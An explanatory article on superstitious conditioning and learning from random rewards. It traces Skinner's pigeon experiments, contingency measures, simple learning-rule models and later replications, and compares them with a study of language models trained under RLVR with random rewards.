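# Superstitious conditioning and learning from random or spurious rewards

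## Reward, contingency and the question of what reward selects

Superstitious conditioning is a change in behaviour that occurs when rewards arrive regardless of what the learner does. Psychologists have studied it in animals and people since the 1940s. Since 2025, machine-learning researchers have reported something that looks similar in language models.

In the classic study, *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the American psychologist B. F. Skinner described hungry pigeons that received food at regular intervals regardless of what they did. One bird took to turning counter-clockwise about the cage, two or three times between feedings. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on mathematics problems and rewarded its answers at random. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21.4 percentage points, although the rewards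 carried no information about which answers were right.

The chance rewards may have changed behaviour by themselves, or the pigeon and the model may already have been disposed to behave that way, so that almost any reward would have brought it out. Both may have contributed. The question throughout the subject is how much of the resulting behaviour was selected by reinforcement and how much came from the learner's existing dispositions.

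### The law of effect and two kinds of conditioning

Reinforcement is the strengthening of behaviour by what follows it. The American psychologist Thorndike stated the classic form of this idea, the law of effect, in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). According to this law, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation, and so more likely to recur. Discomfort weakens the connection. Thorndike defined a satisfying state by the animal's behaviour, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve.

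The law of effect holds only "other things being equal". A response that the animal makes very often can become strongly connected to a situation even if the reward is slight. Delay weakens learning. Thorndike imagined boxes in which turning a button opens the door after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds, and judged that a cat would learn fastest with the shortest delay and almost certainly never learn with the longest. He also thought that some responses connect more readily than others with a given situation. He held that an animal meets a difficulty with responses supplied by its inherited and acquired nature, rather than with random movements. Relief then strengthens one of those responses, so from the start the law of effect described reward as selecting among responses it had not created.

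Skinner kept Thorndike's law of effect but set aside his bonds between situation and response. He measured how often an animal responds, and in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* he described operant behaviour as behaviour that acts on the environment and whose consequences alter its rate. A rat that presses a lever more often because presses bring food has undergone operant conditioning. In Pavlovian conditioning, named after the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, the experimenter pairs a neutral stimulus, such as the sound of a metronome, with food, and a dog comes to salivate at the sound. The food follows the sound whether or not the dog salivates. Both kinds of learning can fade, which psychologists call extinction. The rat presses less once presses stop bringing food, and the dog stops salivating once the metronome has sounded often enough without food.

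Feeding by the clock can be interpreted as either operant or Pavlovian conditioning. Skinner took it to be accidental operant conditioning. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, pointed out that food at regular intervals is also a standard Pavlovian arrangement, with the time since the last feeding as the signal. On that reading, a bird might come to show food-related behavior when food is nearly due, without any response being accidentally strengthened. The procedure is the same either way, so it cannot settle which process is at work.

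### Contingency and contiguity

Thorndike's law requires that satisfaction follow closely on the response. It does not require that the response bring the satisfaction about. Those are different relations, and most of the confusion in this field comes from running them together. Contiguity is closeness in time between an act and an outcome. Contingency is dependence: the act makes the outcome more likely, or less likely, than it would otherwise be. *Context and Time in Causal Learning* gives the usual measure, written ΔP:

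ΔP = P(outcome | act) − P(outcome | no act)

ΔP is the probability of an outcome when an act occurs minus its probability when the act does not. It runs from +1, where the outcome comes always and only with the act, to −1, where the act always prevents an outcome that would otherwise occur. If food arrives on 60 per cent of the occasions when a rat presses a lever and on 20 per cent of those when it does not, ΔP is 0.4. If the experimenter then raises the free food to 60 per cent, ΔP drops to zero, even though food is still as likely to follow a press and follows it just as closely. At 80 per cent free food, ΔP is −0.2, and the rat would get more food by not pressing.

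Skinner used rituals for changing one's luck at cards as an everyday comparison. A player taps the table before the deal and, seconds later, picks up a strong hand. The tap and the hand are in close contiguity, but the cards would have fallen the same way without the tap. If the player then taps at every deal, the tapping is superstitious behaviour, because it persists as if it produced an outcome that does not depend on it. The term does not specify how the habit arose. One proposed explanation is adventitious reinforcement, in which a reward happens to follow an act and strengthens it.

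Skinner used "contingent" more loosely. In the pigeon paper he remarked that to call a reinforcement contingent on a response may mean only that it follows the response, and he presumed that conditioning needs only order and proximity in time. If he was right, a learner cannot avoid being fooled by coincidence. *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* mentions another possibility, that contingency may itself be computed from many contiguities. An animal that registers how often food comes without the act, as well as with it, could in principle discover that the act makes no difference. It would need a fair number of occasions to do so, because a single coincidence looks the same whether or not there is a contingency behind it.

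### What varies and what reward keeps

In Thorndike's account, an animal by nature makes several responses, and relief strengthens one of them. This resembles natural selection, and Skinner later made the resemblance central to his thinking. In *Selection by Consequences* (1981) he described such selection as a causal mode "found only in living things, or in machines made by living things". Reward retains some variations in behaviour, much as the environment retains some variations among organisms.

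Staddon and Simmelhag distinguished "principles of behavioral variation" from "principles of reinforcement". Principles of variation cover whatever originates behaviour, including past experience in similar situations, exploration and responses typical of the species. Principles of reinforcement cover the elimination of behaviours that are less closely associated with reward than others. Staddon and Simmelhag argued that reinforcement in this sense can explain nothing where no contingency exists. In their analogy, white mice bred for twenty generations without selection for colour will still be white, and it would be absurd to credit "accidental selection" because the original stock was white. By the same reasoning, what a pigeon does when food arrives regardless of its behaviour reflects the nature of pigeons.

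The argument is good, but it assumes a breeding stock with no variety. In a small colony of white and brown mice, one colour may well disappear by chance, a process geneticists call drift. Staddon and Simmelhag allowed for something similar. After one or a few rewards, an animal may be unable to distinguish a real contingency from an accident, and a passing superstition could result. They found this much less convincing as an explanation of lasting habits.

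Three separate things can shape behaviour under reward. The first is the supply of behaviour, meaning what the learner would do, or is disposed to learn, before the rewards in question. For an animal this is its repertoire, for a person it includes beliefs, and for a language model it is whatever earlier training left behind. Staddon writes in *Behavior—Evolution Parallels* that reinforcement can only work with the variation available. The second is the information that the reward's arrival gives about which behaviour is right. The third is the bias of the learning rule, which can favour some behaviours even when the reward does not. This bias is the least familiar of the three, and a small calculation may make it clearer.

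Suppose a learner performs act A on 80 per cent of trials and act B on the other 20, and is rewarded at random. Each reward moves the probability of the act just performed one tenth of the way towards 1. A reward after A therefore raises A's probability from 0.80 to 0.82, and a reward after B lowers it from 0.80 to 0.72. A is rewarded four times as often, but each of its rewards changes the probability by a quarter as much, so the average change is zero. Each learner's probabilities still fluctuate until it performs only one of the acts. Because the average probability of A across many such learners stays at 0.80, about 80 per cent of them end up always doing A and 20 per cent always doing B. Every learner develops a fixed habit, even though the rewards did not depend on what it did and the learning rule favoured neither act.

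If every reward instead moves the probability by the same 0.02, whichever act came before it, A is still rewarded four times as often as B, but B's rewards no longer count for more. A therefore becomes more common on average, even though the rewards are still pure chance. This rule is biased because it amplifies whichever act was already most common.

Neither rule is a serious model of a pigeon or a language model, but the distinction still applies. Shao and colleagues attributed their coin-toss result to a bias in the training rule that can amplify behaviour the model already tends to produce, though other researchers dispute this explanation. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, put more weight on the supply, especially the model's state when training begins and the wording of the questions it receives.

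### Truthful, noisy, random and negatively related rewards

The information in a reward is easier to pin down than the other two. In mathematics training the reward usually comes from an automatic checker, which can go wrong in two ways. It can reward a wrong answer (a false positive) or refuse a right one (a false negative). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, write the rates of these errors as ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ and summarise the checker's usefulness in a single number:

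J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A right answer earns the reward with probability 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one with probability ρ⁺. J is the first probability minus the second, so it equals ΔP with "a right answer" in place of the act. Rewards fall into four kinds according to the value of J, illustrated below with invented probabilities.

| Kind of reward | Chance of reward for a right answer | Chance of reward for a wrong answer | J |
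|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Noisy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Negatively related | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

Most real checkers are noisy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard example, a model that solves a problem correctly but formats the answer in a way the checker does not expect. A program that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key says "1/2", even though the two are equal. Someone usually has to create a negatively related reward deliberately, for example by filling the answer key with wrong answers. Shao and colleagues use "spurious" for rewards with little, no or even negative correlation with the correct answer, so a coin toss is only one kind of spurious reward.

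However, J fully describes a checker only if the checker's errors depend solely on whether the answer is right. Gupta and Joshi call such errors random and distinguish them from systematic errors, which depend on some other property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A learner can pick up on systematic errors. Suppose a checker rewards every boxed answer, right or wrong, and right and wrong answers are equally likely to be boxed. J is then zero, as it is for a reward set by coin toss. But the coin toss depends on nothing in the response, while this reward depends entirely on the box, so training will produce a great many boxed answers.

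The pigeon's clock differs from both. The food it delivers is independent of behaviour but arrives at regular intervals, so a bird can learn when food is due even though there is nothing to learn about how to get it. An act that the bird tends to perform late in the interval will also come just before food more often than an early one, without making the food come sooner. Random rewards in language-model training have no such regularity, and conclusions carried from pigeons to language models, or back, have to allow for that difference.

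### Pretraining, RLVR and benchmark scores

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run the model over an enormous quantity of text, mainly from the web, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Some then add mid-training, which uses what Mao and colleagues describe as a curated mixture of high-quality and task-focused data. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts everything after the large-scale training on web text as post-training. By the time post-training begins, a model may already work through maths problems in several styles, some of which lead to right answers more often than others.

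Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a form of post-training named by *Tulu 3* (2024). The model generates several complete responses, called rollouts, to a question with a known answer. The rollouts differ because the program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A checking program then extracts the final answer from each rollout and compares it with the known answer. To make extraction easier, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) required the model to give its final answer in a specified format, such as inside a box. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

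Next, the training rule compares the rollouts' scores. GRPO, a widely used rule, makes each token of a rollout more probable if the rollout scored above its group's average and less probable if it scored below. If every rollout in the group has the same score, that question doesn't change the weights. The process repeats with other questions for hundreds of rounds. The reward is only a number in a formula, and the procedure never shows the model a worked solution, so it can raise the probability only of things the model has itself produced.

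*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes RLVR as letting a model explore different reasoning paths and reinforcing those that lead to correct outcomes, which closely matches the view of reward as selection. Shao and colleagues replaced the correctness check with a random score of 1 or 0, each equally likely regardless of what the rollout contained, and left the rest of the procedure unchanged.

They measured the result on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The score is the percentage that the model gets right. Their main benchmark, MATH-500, has 500 mathematics problems, so a gain of 21.4 points means about 107 more correct answers. The same gain could come from better reasoning, from finishing more often in a format that the checker can read, or from reproducing answers that appeared in the model's pretraining data, a problem known as contamination.

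## Skinner's pigeons and the accidental-reinforcement account

Skinner's 1948 paper is five pages long, with a single graph, and describes its observations mostly in words. Skinner attributes what he observed to adventitious reinforcement, adding that each chance pairing of an act with food makes another such pairing more likely. A reader can accept the observations and still doubt this explanation.

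### The experiment of 1948

Skinner held each pigeon at 75 per cent of its well-fed weight to keep it hungry, and put it in an experimental cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird did. The hopper stayed for five seconds while the bird ate, then swung away.

Six of the eight birds developed a response so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting it. One bird turned counter-clockwise, and another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage. A third made a tossing movement, as if it were putting its head under an invisible bar and lifting it. Two birds swung the head and body like a pendulum, sharply from right to left and more slowly back, sometimes taking a few steps. The sixth made pecking or brushing movements towards the floor without touching it.

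The birds typically repeated these acts five or six times between feedings. Apart from the turning, each bird almost always performed its act in the same part of the cage and facing some feature of it. Skinner concluded that the bird had learned to respond to something in its surroundings rather than merely to make a string of movements.

Skinner also noted that none of the acts had any noticeable strength while the birds were getting used to the cage, before the feeding began. This is his main evidence that the feeding produced them, but it doesn't show that chance pairings of act and food were the cause. Before the feeding began there were neither chance pairings nor food, so Staddon and Simmelhag's Pavlovian reading could also explain the change.

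Skinner's paper omits many details that a reader would now want. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, lists among them the number of sessions, the exact intervals, how Skinner identified the responses, and how close in time each response came to food. The last omission matters most because Skinner's explanation depends on what each bird was doing when the hopper arrived, particularly in the first few feedings, and he gives no record of this for most of the birds.

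### Interval length, drift and extinction

Skinner found 15 seconds between feedings a very effective interval and one minute much less so. He gave two reasons. First, a pigeon's behaviour becomes more varied as time passes after a meal, so if food returns quickly, the bird is likely to be doing the same thing as last time. He imagined a hundred photographs taken two seconds after the hopper withdrew, which would show the bird near the hopper, probably looking towards the wall where it vanished or turning to one side. A hundred taken after ten seconds would show it all over the cage, doing many different things. Second, a longer wait leaves room for more responses that food does not follow, and each of these weakens the habit a little.

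The interval mattered less once a bird had a habit. Skinner lengthened it to two minutes for one bird, which kept responding at a high rate with no sign of weakening. He watched another bird for many hours with food once a minute, and its response gradually changed. At first the bird moved its head sharply to the left. The movement grew more energetic until the whole body turned and the bird took a step or two. After many hours, the step had become the main feature, a definite hop from the right foot to the left.

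Accidental reinforcement would be expected to produce changes like this, because the food came on a clock whatever the bird did. Food was as likely to follow a large head movement as a small one, so nothing kept the movement's form fixed. This doesn't explain why the movement kept growing instead of varying in both directions, and one bird is too few to tell whether the growth was more than chance.

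The hop was vigorous enough to record, so Skinner stood the bird on a large tambour, a drum-like platform, connected to a smaller one that closed an electrical contact at each step. After eating, the bird waited for 10, 15 or even 20 seconds, then began to hop rapidly and continued until the food came. Pigeons show the same pattern when food comes at regular intervals but does depend on a response. The paper provides a proper record of the act leading up to food only for this bird.

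Skinner then switched off the clock. The bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it was making few or no hops in a 10- or 15-minute period. When he restarted the clock, with food still coming once a minute, the hopping returned. The first feeding had a slight effect and the second a greater one, and the rate climbed smoothly back to its old level. He extinguished the hop a second time and restarted the feeding, but this time the bird started walking around the cage, and the hop never reappeared.

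Skinner called the first recovery "reconditioning", but his explanation does not fit it well. The bird had hardly hopped for 20 minutes, so the first free meal is unlikely to have arrived during a hop, yet hopping began to recover almost at once. Perhaps the food itself brought the hop back, since for many hours the bird had hopped only in a cage where food kept arriving. The change to walking fits the accidental-reinforcement account better, because after extinction the bird could easily have been doing something else when the food resumed, but both observations come from one bird.

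### What the clock selects

Near the end of the paper, Skinner qualified the claim that his birds had learned without any contingency. Pigeons do much the same things in much the same order after eating, so food delivered every 15 seconds reinforces a limited group of acts that they often perform 15 seconds after a meal. Once food has strengthened one of these acts, the group narrows further. Skinner described the result as an "over-all net contingency".

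This is a contingency only in Skinner's looser sense, since ΔP was zero throughout. But the concession means that the pigeon's ordinary habits after a meal determine which acts the food can strengthen.

Skinner made a related point about a bowler who twists his arm and shoulder after releasing the ball, when twisting can no longer affect it. He thought the particular movement came from earlier ones made while the bowler still held the ball, when twisting did change its direction. He said the comparison with the pigeons still held because he was concerned with why a response persists, not with which response it is. He took the variety of the pigeons' responses as a sign that no such prior learning had fixed their form. He added that whether pigeons have unlearned behaviour suited to producing a given effect was "under investigation".

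The paper is therefore mainly a theory of why superstitious behavior persists. It explains how the behavior starts only by the sequence of acts that follows a meal and by chance in the first pairings of an act with food.

### Signals that gain control by accident

If food can strengthen an act it follows by chance, it might also give significance to a light that happens to be on at the time. William Morse and Skinner tested this in 1957. Cuellar (1972), in *Some Discriminative Functions of An Incidental Stimulus Adventitiously Associated with Reinforcement*, describes their procedure. A pigeon's pecks at an orange disc occasionally produced food. The food became available at unpredictable times, on average every 30 minutes, and the next peck delivered it. Once an hour, regardless of when food was available, a blue light appeared behind the disc for four minutes.

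The blue light nevertheless came to affect how fast the birds pecked. Some pecked faster when it was on and others slowed to a low rate. Morse and Skinner attributed the difference to chance. They wrote that a stimulus present when food follows a response may gain control over that response, even if the stimulus is there by accident (extract in B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Cumulative Record. Chapter 41*, 2024). They called the faster pecking a "positive sensory superstition". If food happened to come relatively rarely while the light was on, pecking during it would fall, which they called "a sort of negative sensory superstition" (another extract from the B. F. Skinner Foundation).

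The blue light was on for a fifteenth of the time and food came about twice an hour, so a bird could expect one meal in blue light every seven or eight hours. A couple of early meals in the light, or several days without one, could easily happen by chance, and either could make the light look like a useful signal.

Once a bird slowed its pecking during the blue light, its own behaviour could make the light seem to signal that no food was available. Meals that became available during the light went uncollected because the bird was not pecking, and its first peck after the light went off then produced food. A peck during the light would have worked just as well. Cuellar saw this pattern in his own study and credits Morse and Skinner with noticing it before him.

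Cuellar's study used two pigeons, a red light in place of the blue, and meals that became available about once a minute. Over 45 sessions, each bird sometimes pecked faster in the red light and sometimes slower. One bird was fairly stable, the other fluctuated from one presentation to the next, and neither reached a final state. Both slowed most when the light first appeared. Chance pairings can hardly explain that early effect, which looks more like a reaction to something new. Cuellar took much the same view, attributing the slowing mostly to accidental reinforcement that maintained a reaction the birds had already shown.

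Not every odd ritual in a conditioning cage results from accidental reinforcement. In *Delayed Matching in the Pigeon*, a bird saw a flickering or a steady light and had to choose the matching one after a delay. During the delay, one bird backed away and waved its head if the light had flickered, and pecked the top of the bar that had shown the light if it had been steady. Sometimes it switched from waving to pecking, and then it almost always wrongly chose the steady light. The experimenter had not required either ritual, but the bird seems to have used them to remember which light it had seen. The waving probably made food more likely, in which case it was not superstitious.

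### Habits that free food keeps going

In 1966, Richard Herrnstein, an American psychologist who worked with Skinner's methods, observed that the acts in Skinner's report, such as head-bobbing and pecking, were typical of pigeons anyway. According to Cuellar, Herrnstein thought accidental pairings merely accentuated responses that were already dominant in the birds.

Herrnstein and Morse tested the idea by deliberately making one act dominant. They rewarded a pigeon for pecking a lit disc, at intervals of 11 seconds, and ended each session at the fortieth meal. After nine sessions they disconnected the disc and fed the bird every 11 seconds whatever it did. Over the next 21 daily sessions, the pecking declined slightly but stayed at a substantial level. If these sessions also had 40 meals each, the bird received about 840 meals that did not depend on its pecking.

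This experiment is better controlled than Skinner's demonstration, because the experimenters chose the act in advance and could count it automatically. But it concerns only how a habit continues, since a genuine contingency had already established the pecking. Free food then helped to maintain the pecking, or at least failed to remove it. Comparing these birds with trained birds that received no further food would show how much of the persistence depended on the free food, and testing untrained birds would show whether free food could have started the pecking.

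Herrnstein also pointed out that accidental reinforcement can operate within an act that does earn food. An apparatus that counts pecks requires a certain force at a certain place, but not a particular duration, a particular interval before the next peck, or a particular posture or movement of the rest of the body. Food may strengthen whatever the bird happened to do in those respects. In an example that Cuellar repeats, Charles Ferster and Skinner described a pigeon that pecked the panel beside the disc before pecking the disc itself. The extra peck earned nothing, but it persisted for a considerable time and slowed the bird down.

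Psychologists soon extended the idea beyond food. In two experiments in the 1960s, rats that had learned to end an electric shock by pressing a lever kept pressing after the experimenters made the shock stop on its own. One rat also pressed a second lever that had never had any effect. The shock must quite often have stopped after a press, so accidental reinforcement is a natural explanation, although all the rats had learned to press when pressing worked.

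### A learning rule for chance pairings

Skinner gave his explanation only in words. A simple rule makes it exact and reveals some consequences that are not obvious from the words. Bush and Mosteller (1953), in *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning*, described learning as a series of events, each of which changes the probabilities of the learner's responses. They allowed for the special case in which one kind of event leaves these probabilities unchanged. If that event is the absence of reward, the result is what engineers later called the linear reward-inaction rule. Narendra and Thathachar (1974), in *Learning Automata*, a survey of simple learning machines, trace the rule to this work in psychology.

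Let pᵢ be the probability that a bird is performing act i when the food arrives. If act i is under way at that moment, the rule is:

pᵢ becomes pᵢ + a(1 − pᵢ)

pⱼ becomes (1 − a)pⱼ for every other act j

The learning rate a is a number between 0 and 1, and it was one tenth in the earlier example of acts A and B. Nothing changes between feedings.

Suppose a bird has three acts, turning, head-tossing and pecking at the floor, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that a is 0.2. If food arrives while the bird is tossing its head, the probability of tossing rises by 0.2 × 0.7, from 0.3 to 0.44, while turning falls to 0.48 and pecking to 0.08. If the next meal also arrives during a toss, the probability of tossing rises to about 0.55, making it the bird's most likely act. The chance that the first two meals both arrive during head-tossing is 0.3 × 0.44, or about 13 per cent. Skinner described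 this snowball effect, in which one pairing makes another more probable.

The table gives all three things that could happen at the first feeding.

| Act under way when food comes | Chance of this | Turning afterwards | Tossing afterwards | Pecking afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Tossing | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Pecking | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
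| Average, weighted by chance | | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Every possible outcome changes the bird, but the average of the outcomes is exactly where it started. This is true for any starting probabilities and any learning rate. Act i is under way with probability pᵢ and then gains a(1 − pᵢ). With probability 1 − pᵢ some other act is under way, and act i loses apᵢ. The average change is therefore

pᵢ × a(1 − pᵢ) − (1 − pᵢ) × apᵢ = 0

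Even so, every bird ends up with a single act, as in the earlier example. The quantity p(1 − p) measures how unsettled an act is, since it is zero only when the bird always or never performs the act. Each feeding multiplies the average of this quantity by 1 − a². When a is 0.2, the multiplier is 0.96, so the average halves about every 17 feedings, or roughly every four minutes if food comes every 15 seconds.

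Norman (1968), in *On the Linear Model with Two Absorbing Barriers*, proved the general result for two responses. The probability of a response converges, with probability 1, to either 0 or 1. These values are "absorbing", meaning that the learner never leaves them. If the two responses are equally likely to earn reward, the chance of ending on one of them equals its starting probability. The same holds for three or more acts. The probability of turning changes in the same way whichever other act is under way, so one can treat "turning" and "anything else" as the two responses.

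Out of 100 such birds, about 60 will end up turning, 30 tossing their heads and 10 pecking the floor. Each bird's varied behaviour narrows to one repeated act, but the mixture across the group is the same on the last day as on the first. An experimenter who looked only at the group's average might therefore report that the birds had learned nothing.

In this model, the food makes each bird's behaviour rigid. Chance determines which behaviour that is, though the bird's existing tendencies make some more likely than others.

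The process takes longer when the learning rate is lower. Norman gives a formula for the average number of times a learner switches between two responses before settling on one. The formula gives 9.6 switches for a learning rate of 0.2 and about 182 for a rate of 0.05, counting only what the bird is doing when food comes and treating everything other than turning as a single response. The chance of ending as a turner is 60 per cent in both cases.

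Slow learning helps when one act brings more reward than another. Norman showed that the chance of settling on the worse act becomes extremely small as the learning rate falls, because a slow learner samples both acts many times before settling on one. When neither act affects the reward, the extra samples give the learner no difference to find, and a slow learner becomes superstitious as surely as a fast one but takes longer. Skinner came close to this point when he wrote, in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Contingencies of Reinforcement. Chapter 6*, that a species able to learn from a single reinforcement is "vulnerable to adventitious reinforcement". Under the reward-inaction rule, slower learners are vulnerable too, but they would have little time to show it during a few minutes in a cage.

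### When unrewarded acts weaken

Under a strict reward-inaction rule, the probabilities of a bird's actions change only after a reward. Once the probability of hopping reached one, the bird would keep hopping even if the food were switched off, and it could not take up walking later because the probability of walking would be zero. Skinner's hopping bird did stop hopping and later took up walking, so the rule must include some way for unrewarded acts to weaken.

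*Extended Distributed Learning Automata* (2013) gives the usual addition, a penalty, for any number of acts. When act i goes unrewarded, its probability falls from pᵢ to (1 − b)pᵢ, and the other acts share what it has lost. If there are r acts, the probability of each other act j becomes (1 − b)pⱼ + b/(r − 1). For example, if a bird has three possible acts but only ever tosses its head, and b is 0.02, one toss without food lowers the probability of tossing to 0.98 and raises the probability of each of the other two acts to 0.01. Those acts can now occur when food arrives, so the bird can change its habit.

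Narendra and Thathachar report that learners with such a penalty have no absorbing states, and that their starting point does not affect their eventual behaviour. *Adaptive Learning with Artificial Barriers Yielding Nash Equilibria in General Games* (2022) calls such learners ergodic. The group average also no longer stays constant. With b at 0.02, a single unrewarded moment moves it from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.592, 0.301 and 0.107, slightly closer to equal shares, and over a long enough time the birds' original preferences disappear.

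That last consequence is implausible for pigeons. A pigeon that stops hopping presumably goes back to doing what pigeons usually do, whereas dividing the lost probability equally makes sense for a machine with no information about its options. If each unrewarded moment moved the probabilities slightly towards the bird's original repertoire, the group average would return to that repertoire instead. What replaces a fading superstition therefore depends on what one assumes about the bird's existing tendencies, and can't be determined from the feeding schedule alone.

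When a is much larger than b, habits last a long time but are not permanent, which is roughly what Skinner described. His figures allow a crude estimate of b. If each unrewarded hop multiplies the tendency to hop by 1 − b, and 10,000 hops reduced it to a hundredth of its original strength, then b is a little under 0.0005. If a were 0.2, one meal would strengthen the hop about 400 times as much as one unrewarded hop weakened it.

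The estimate casts doubt on one of Skinner's two reasons why long intervals work badly, that the habit extinguishes between meals. A bird that repeats its act five or six times in 15 seconds would, at the same pace, repeat it 20 to 24 times in a minute. With b so small, those unrewarded repetitions would weaken the habit by only about 1 per cent, far too little to cancel the effect of a meal. Extinction may be much quicker while a habit is new, since the 10,000 hops came from a bird with many hours of practice. In that case, no single value of b would describe both stages. If extinction is not quicker early on, Skinner's other reason would have to explain most of the effect. After a long wait, the bird is likely to be doing something different each time the food arrives.

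### What the account predicts

Skinner's explanation requires an act to be under way, or just finished, when food arrives, but the act need not be related to eating, so a head-toss would work as well as a peck. Steele's main prediction is that the response closest in time to food in the first few feedings should increase over the following ones. Once established, the response should stay at the end of the interval, where food keeps strengthening it. If another act regularly displaced it there while the feeding continued unchanged, closeness to food could not be the whole explanation.

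The length of the interval should also influence the form of the habit. The probabilities in the learning rule are those at the moment of feeding, and a pigeon behaves differently two seconds after a meal than it does fifteen seconds after. Skinner expected that at very short intervals the bird would simply hold its head towards the opening where the hopper had disappeared.

Birds treated alike should develop different habits because the early pairings are a matter of luck, but some may develop the same one. Under the reward-inaction rule, two birds that both start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 will settle on the same act 46 per cent of the time. A bird that loses its habit completely and starts again from the same probabilities has the same 46 per cent chance of returning to it. The two pendulum-swingers among Skinner's six birds are therefore consistent with his account, as is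 the bird that changed from hopping to walking. Skinner took the variety of habits as a sign of accident, and late in life he still insisted that the ritual's form was unpredictable, according to the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection. Chapter 11*.

A habit should last while food keeps arriving at short intervals and fade when the food stops. Longer intervals should make a habit harder to establish, but a habit that is already strong should survive them. Features of the act that the food does not depend on should be able to change, as the head movement changed into a hop. An act that the bird already performs very often, like the trained pecking in Herrnstein and Morse's experiment, should be particularly likely to persist under free food, because the bird will be doing it nearly every time food arrives.

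Similarity between birds counts against the accidental-reinforcement account only if the act they share was initially rare at feeding time. If most pigeons are already turning in circles 15 seconds after a meal, most of them should end up turning, which is consistent with Skinner's account. But suppose an act starts with a probability of 0.1 in each of six birds. Under the reward-inaction rule, the chance that five or more of them will become fixed on it is about 1 in 18,000. The starting probability became important when later experimenters found, as Timberlake and Lucas (1985) recount, that pigeons fed on a timer commonly ended up pecking.

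## What pigeons do between feedings: the detailed replications

Skinner properly recorded the timing of only one act, the hop. Staddon and Simmelhag repeated his experiment and recorded each bird's behaviour second by second.

### Interim activities and terminal responses

The experiment used six pigeons, kept at 80 per cent of their free-feeding weight and given 64 two-second meals a day. On the fixed schedule, food came every 12 seconds whatever the bird did. On the variable schedule, food also came whatever the bird did, but at irregular intervals of 3 to 21 seconds, averaging about 8. On the pecking schedule, the bird got food for its first peck at a lit disc once 12 seconds had passed since the last meal. Four birds had the fixed and variable schedules, one after the other, for 72 to 137 sessions in all. Two of these four then moved to the pecking schedule, and the remaining two of the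 six pigeons had only the pecking schedule.

Simmelhag watched the birds and recorded 16 kinds of behaviour, pressing a button for each. Once a bird had settled down, its behaviour between meals fell into two parts, which Staddon and Simmelhag called interim activities and the terminal response. The terminal response was whatever the bird regularly did just before food. On the fixed schedule, it began six to eight seconds after the last meal and usually continued until the next. Interim activities filled the earlier seconds and included pecking the floor, turning in quarter circles, flapping the wings, side-stepping along the wall that held the hopper, and wandering about with the beak touching the ceiling.

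Interim activities differed from bird to bird, but terminal responses were nearly the same. With one temporary exception, every bird on free food ended the interval by pecking at the hopper wall. Each bird had only a few typical sequences of acts. It sometimes skipped an act but never performed one out of order. Its behaviour varied most just after a meal and least just before one.

On the variable schedule, the birds began their terminal response only about two seconds after eating, which makes sense because the shortest wait was three seconds. No interval lasted between 13 and 21 seconds, so a bird still waiting after 13 seconds had another eight to go. At about that point, one bird pecked less and briefly went back to turning circles. Staddon and Simmelhag took this as evidence that the terminal response follows the likelihood of food from moment to moment. But the 21-second wait occurred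 only once in every 31 feedings, so this part of the bird's record is based on about six intervals.

### The switch to pecking

In the first few sessions, three of the four birds on free food held their heads in the food opening more than anything else. They then abruptly gave this up and began to peck the wall. Accidental reinforcement should have made the first behavior a lasting habit, because it was what the birds were most often doing when food arrived.

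The table shows roughly how many free meals each bird had received before the session in which it first pecked the wall.

| Bird | Free meals before that session | Sessions of free food from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0 | 140 |
| 49 | 450 | 66 |
| 47 | 1,730 | 45 |
| 29 | 2,370 | 96 |

None of the four changed to another terminal response once it had begun to peck. The temporary exception to pecking was Bird 29, which held its head in the opening throughout 26 sessions of irregular feeding and began to peck only after the change to the fixed schedule. It then kept putting its head in the opening as an interim activity, earlier in the interval.

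Bird 49 is the clearest case against Skinner's explanation. For the first few sessions it did almost nothing except hold its head in the opening. It did not peck the wall in any of its first seven sessions, and in the eighth it pecked at nearly full strength. Under the reward-inaction rule with a learning rate of 0.2, twenty meals in a row with its head in the opening would have cut the chance of any other act to about 1 per cent of its original value. Bird 49 probably had well over a hundred such meals. If unrewarded acts also weaken, a new act can appear, but that doesn't explain why all four birds took up the same one and kept it.

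Eating may itself reward pecking, since each peck at the grain brings a mouthful, and the habit may then have spread from the grain to the wall. This would not support Skinner's explanation by accidental reinforcement, because pecks at grain really do produce food. Chance pairings might help to maintain pecking after it appears, but they don't explain well how it displaced an act that food had followed hundreds of times.

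### What a pecking requirement changed

When two of the birds had to start pecking a disc for their food, the order and timing of their behaviour changed surprisingly little. One still pecked the wall as an interim activity, just before it turned to the disc. The other often pecked the disc too lightly to operate the switch. The two birds that had never received free food showed similar interim activities.

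Requiring a peck for food did not make the birds peck faster either. They pecked at various places on the hopper wall when food came regardless of what they did, and at the disc when they had to peck it to be fed. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that making food depend on pecking may mainly determine where a pigeon pecks, rather than how or how often.

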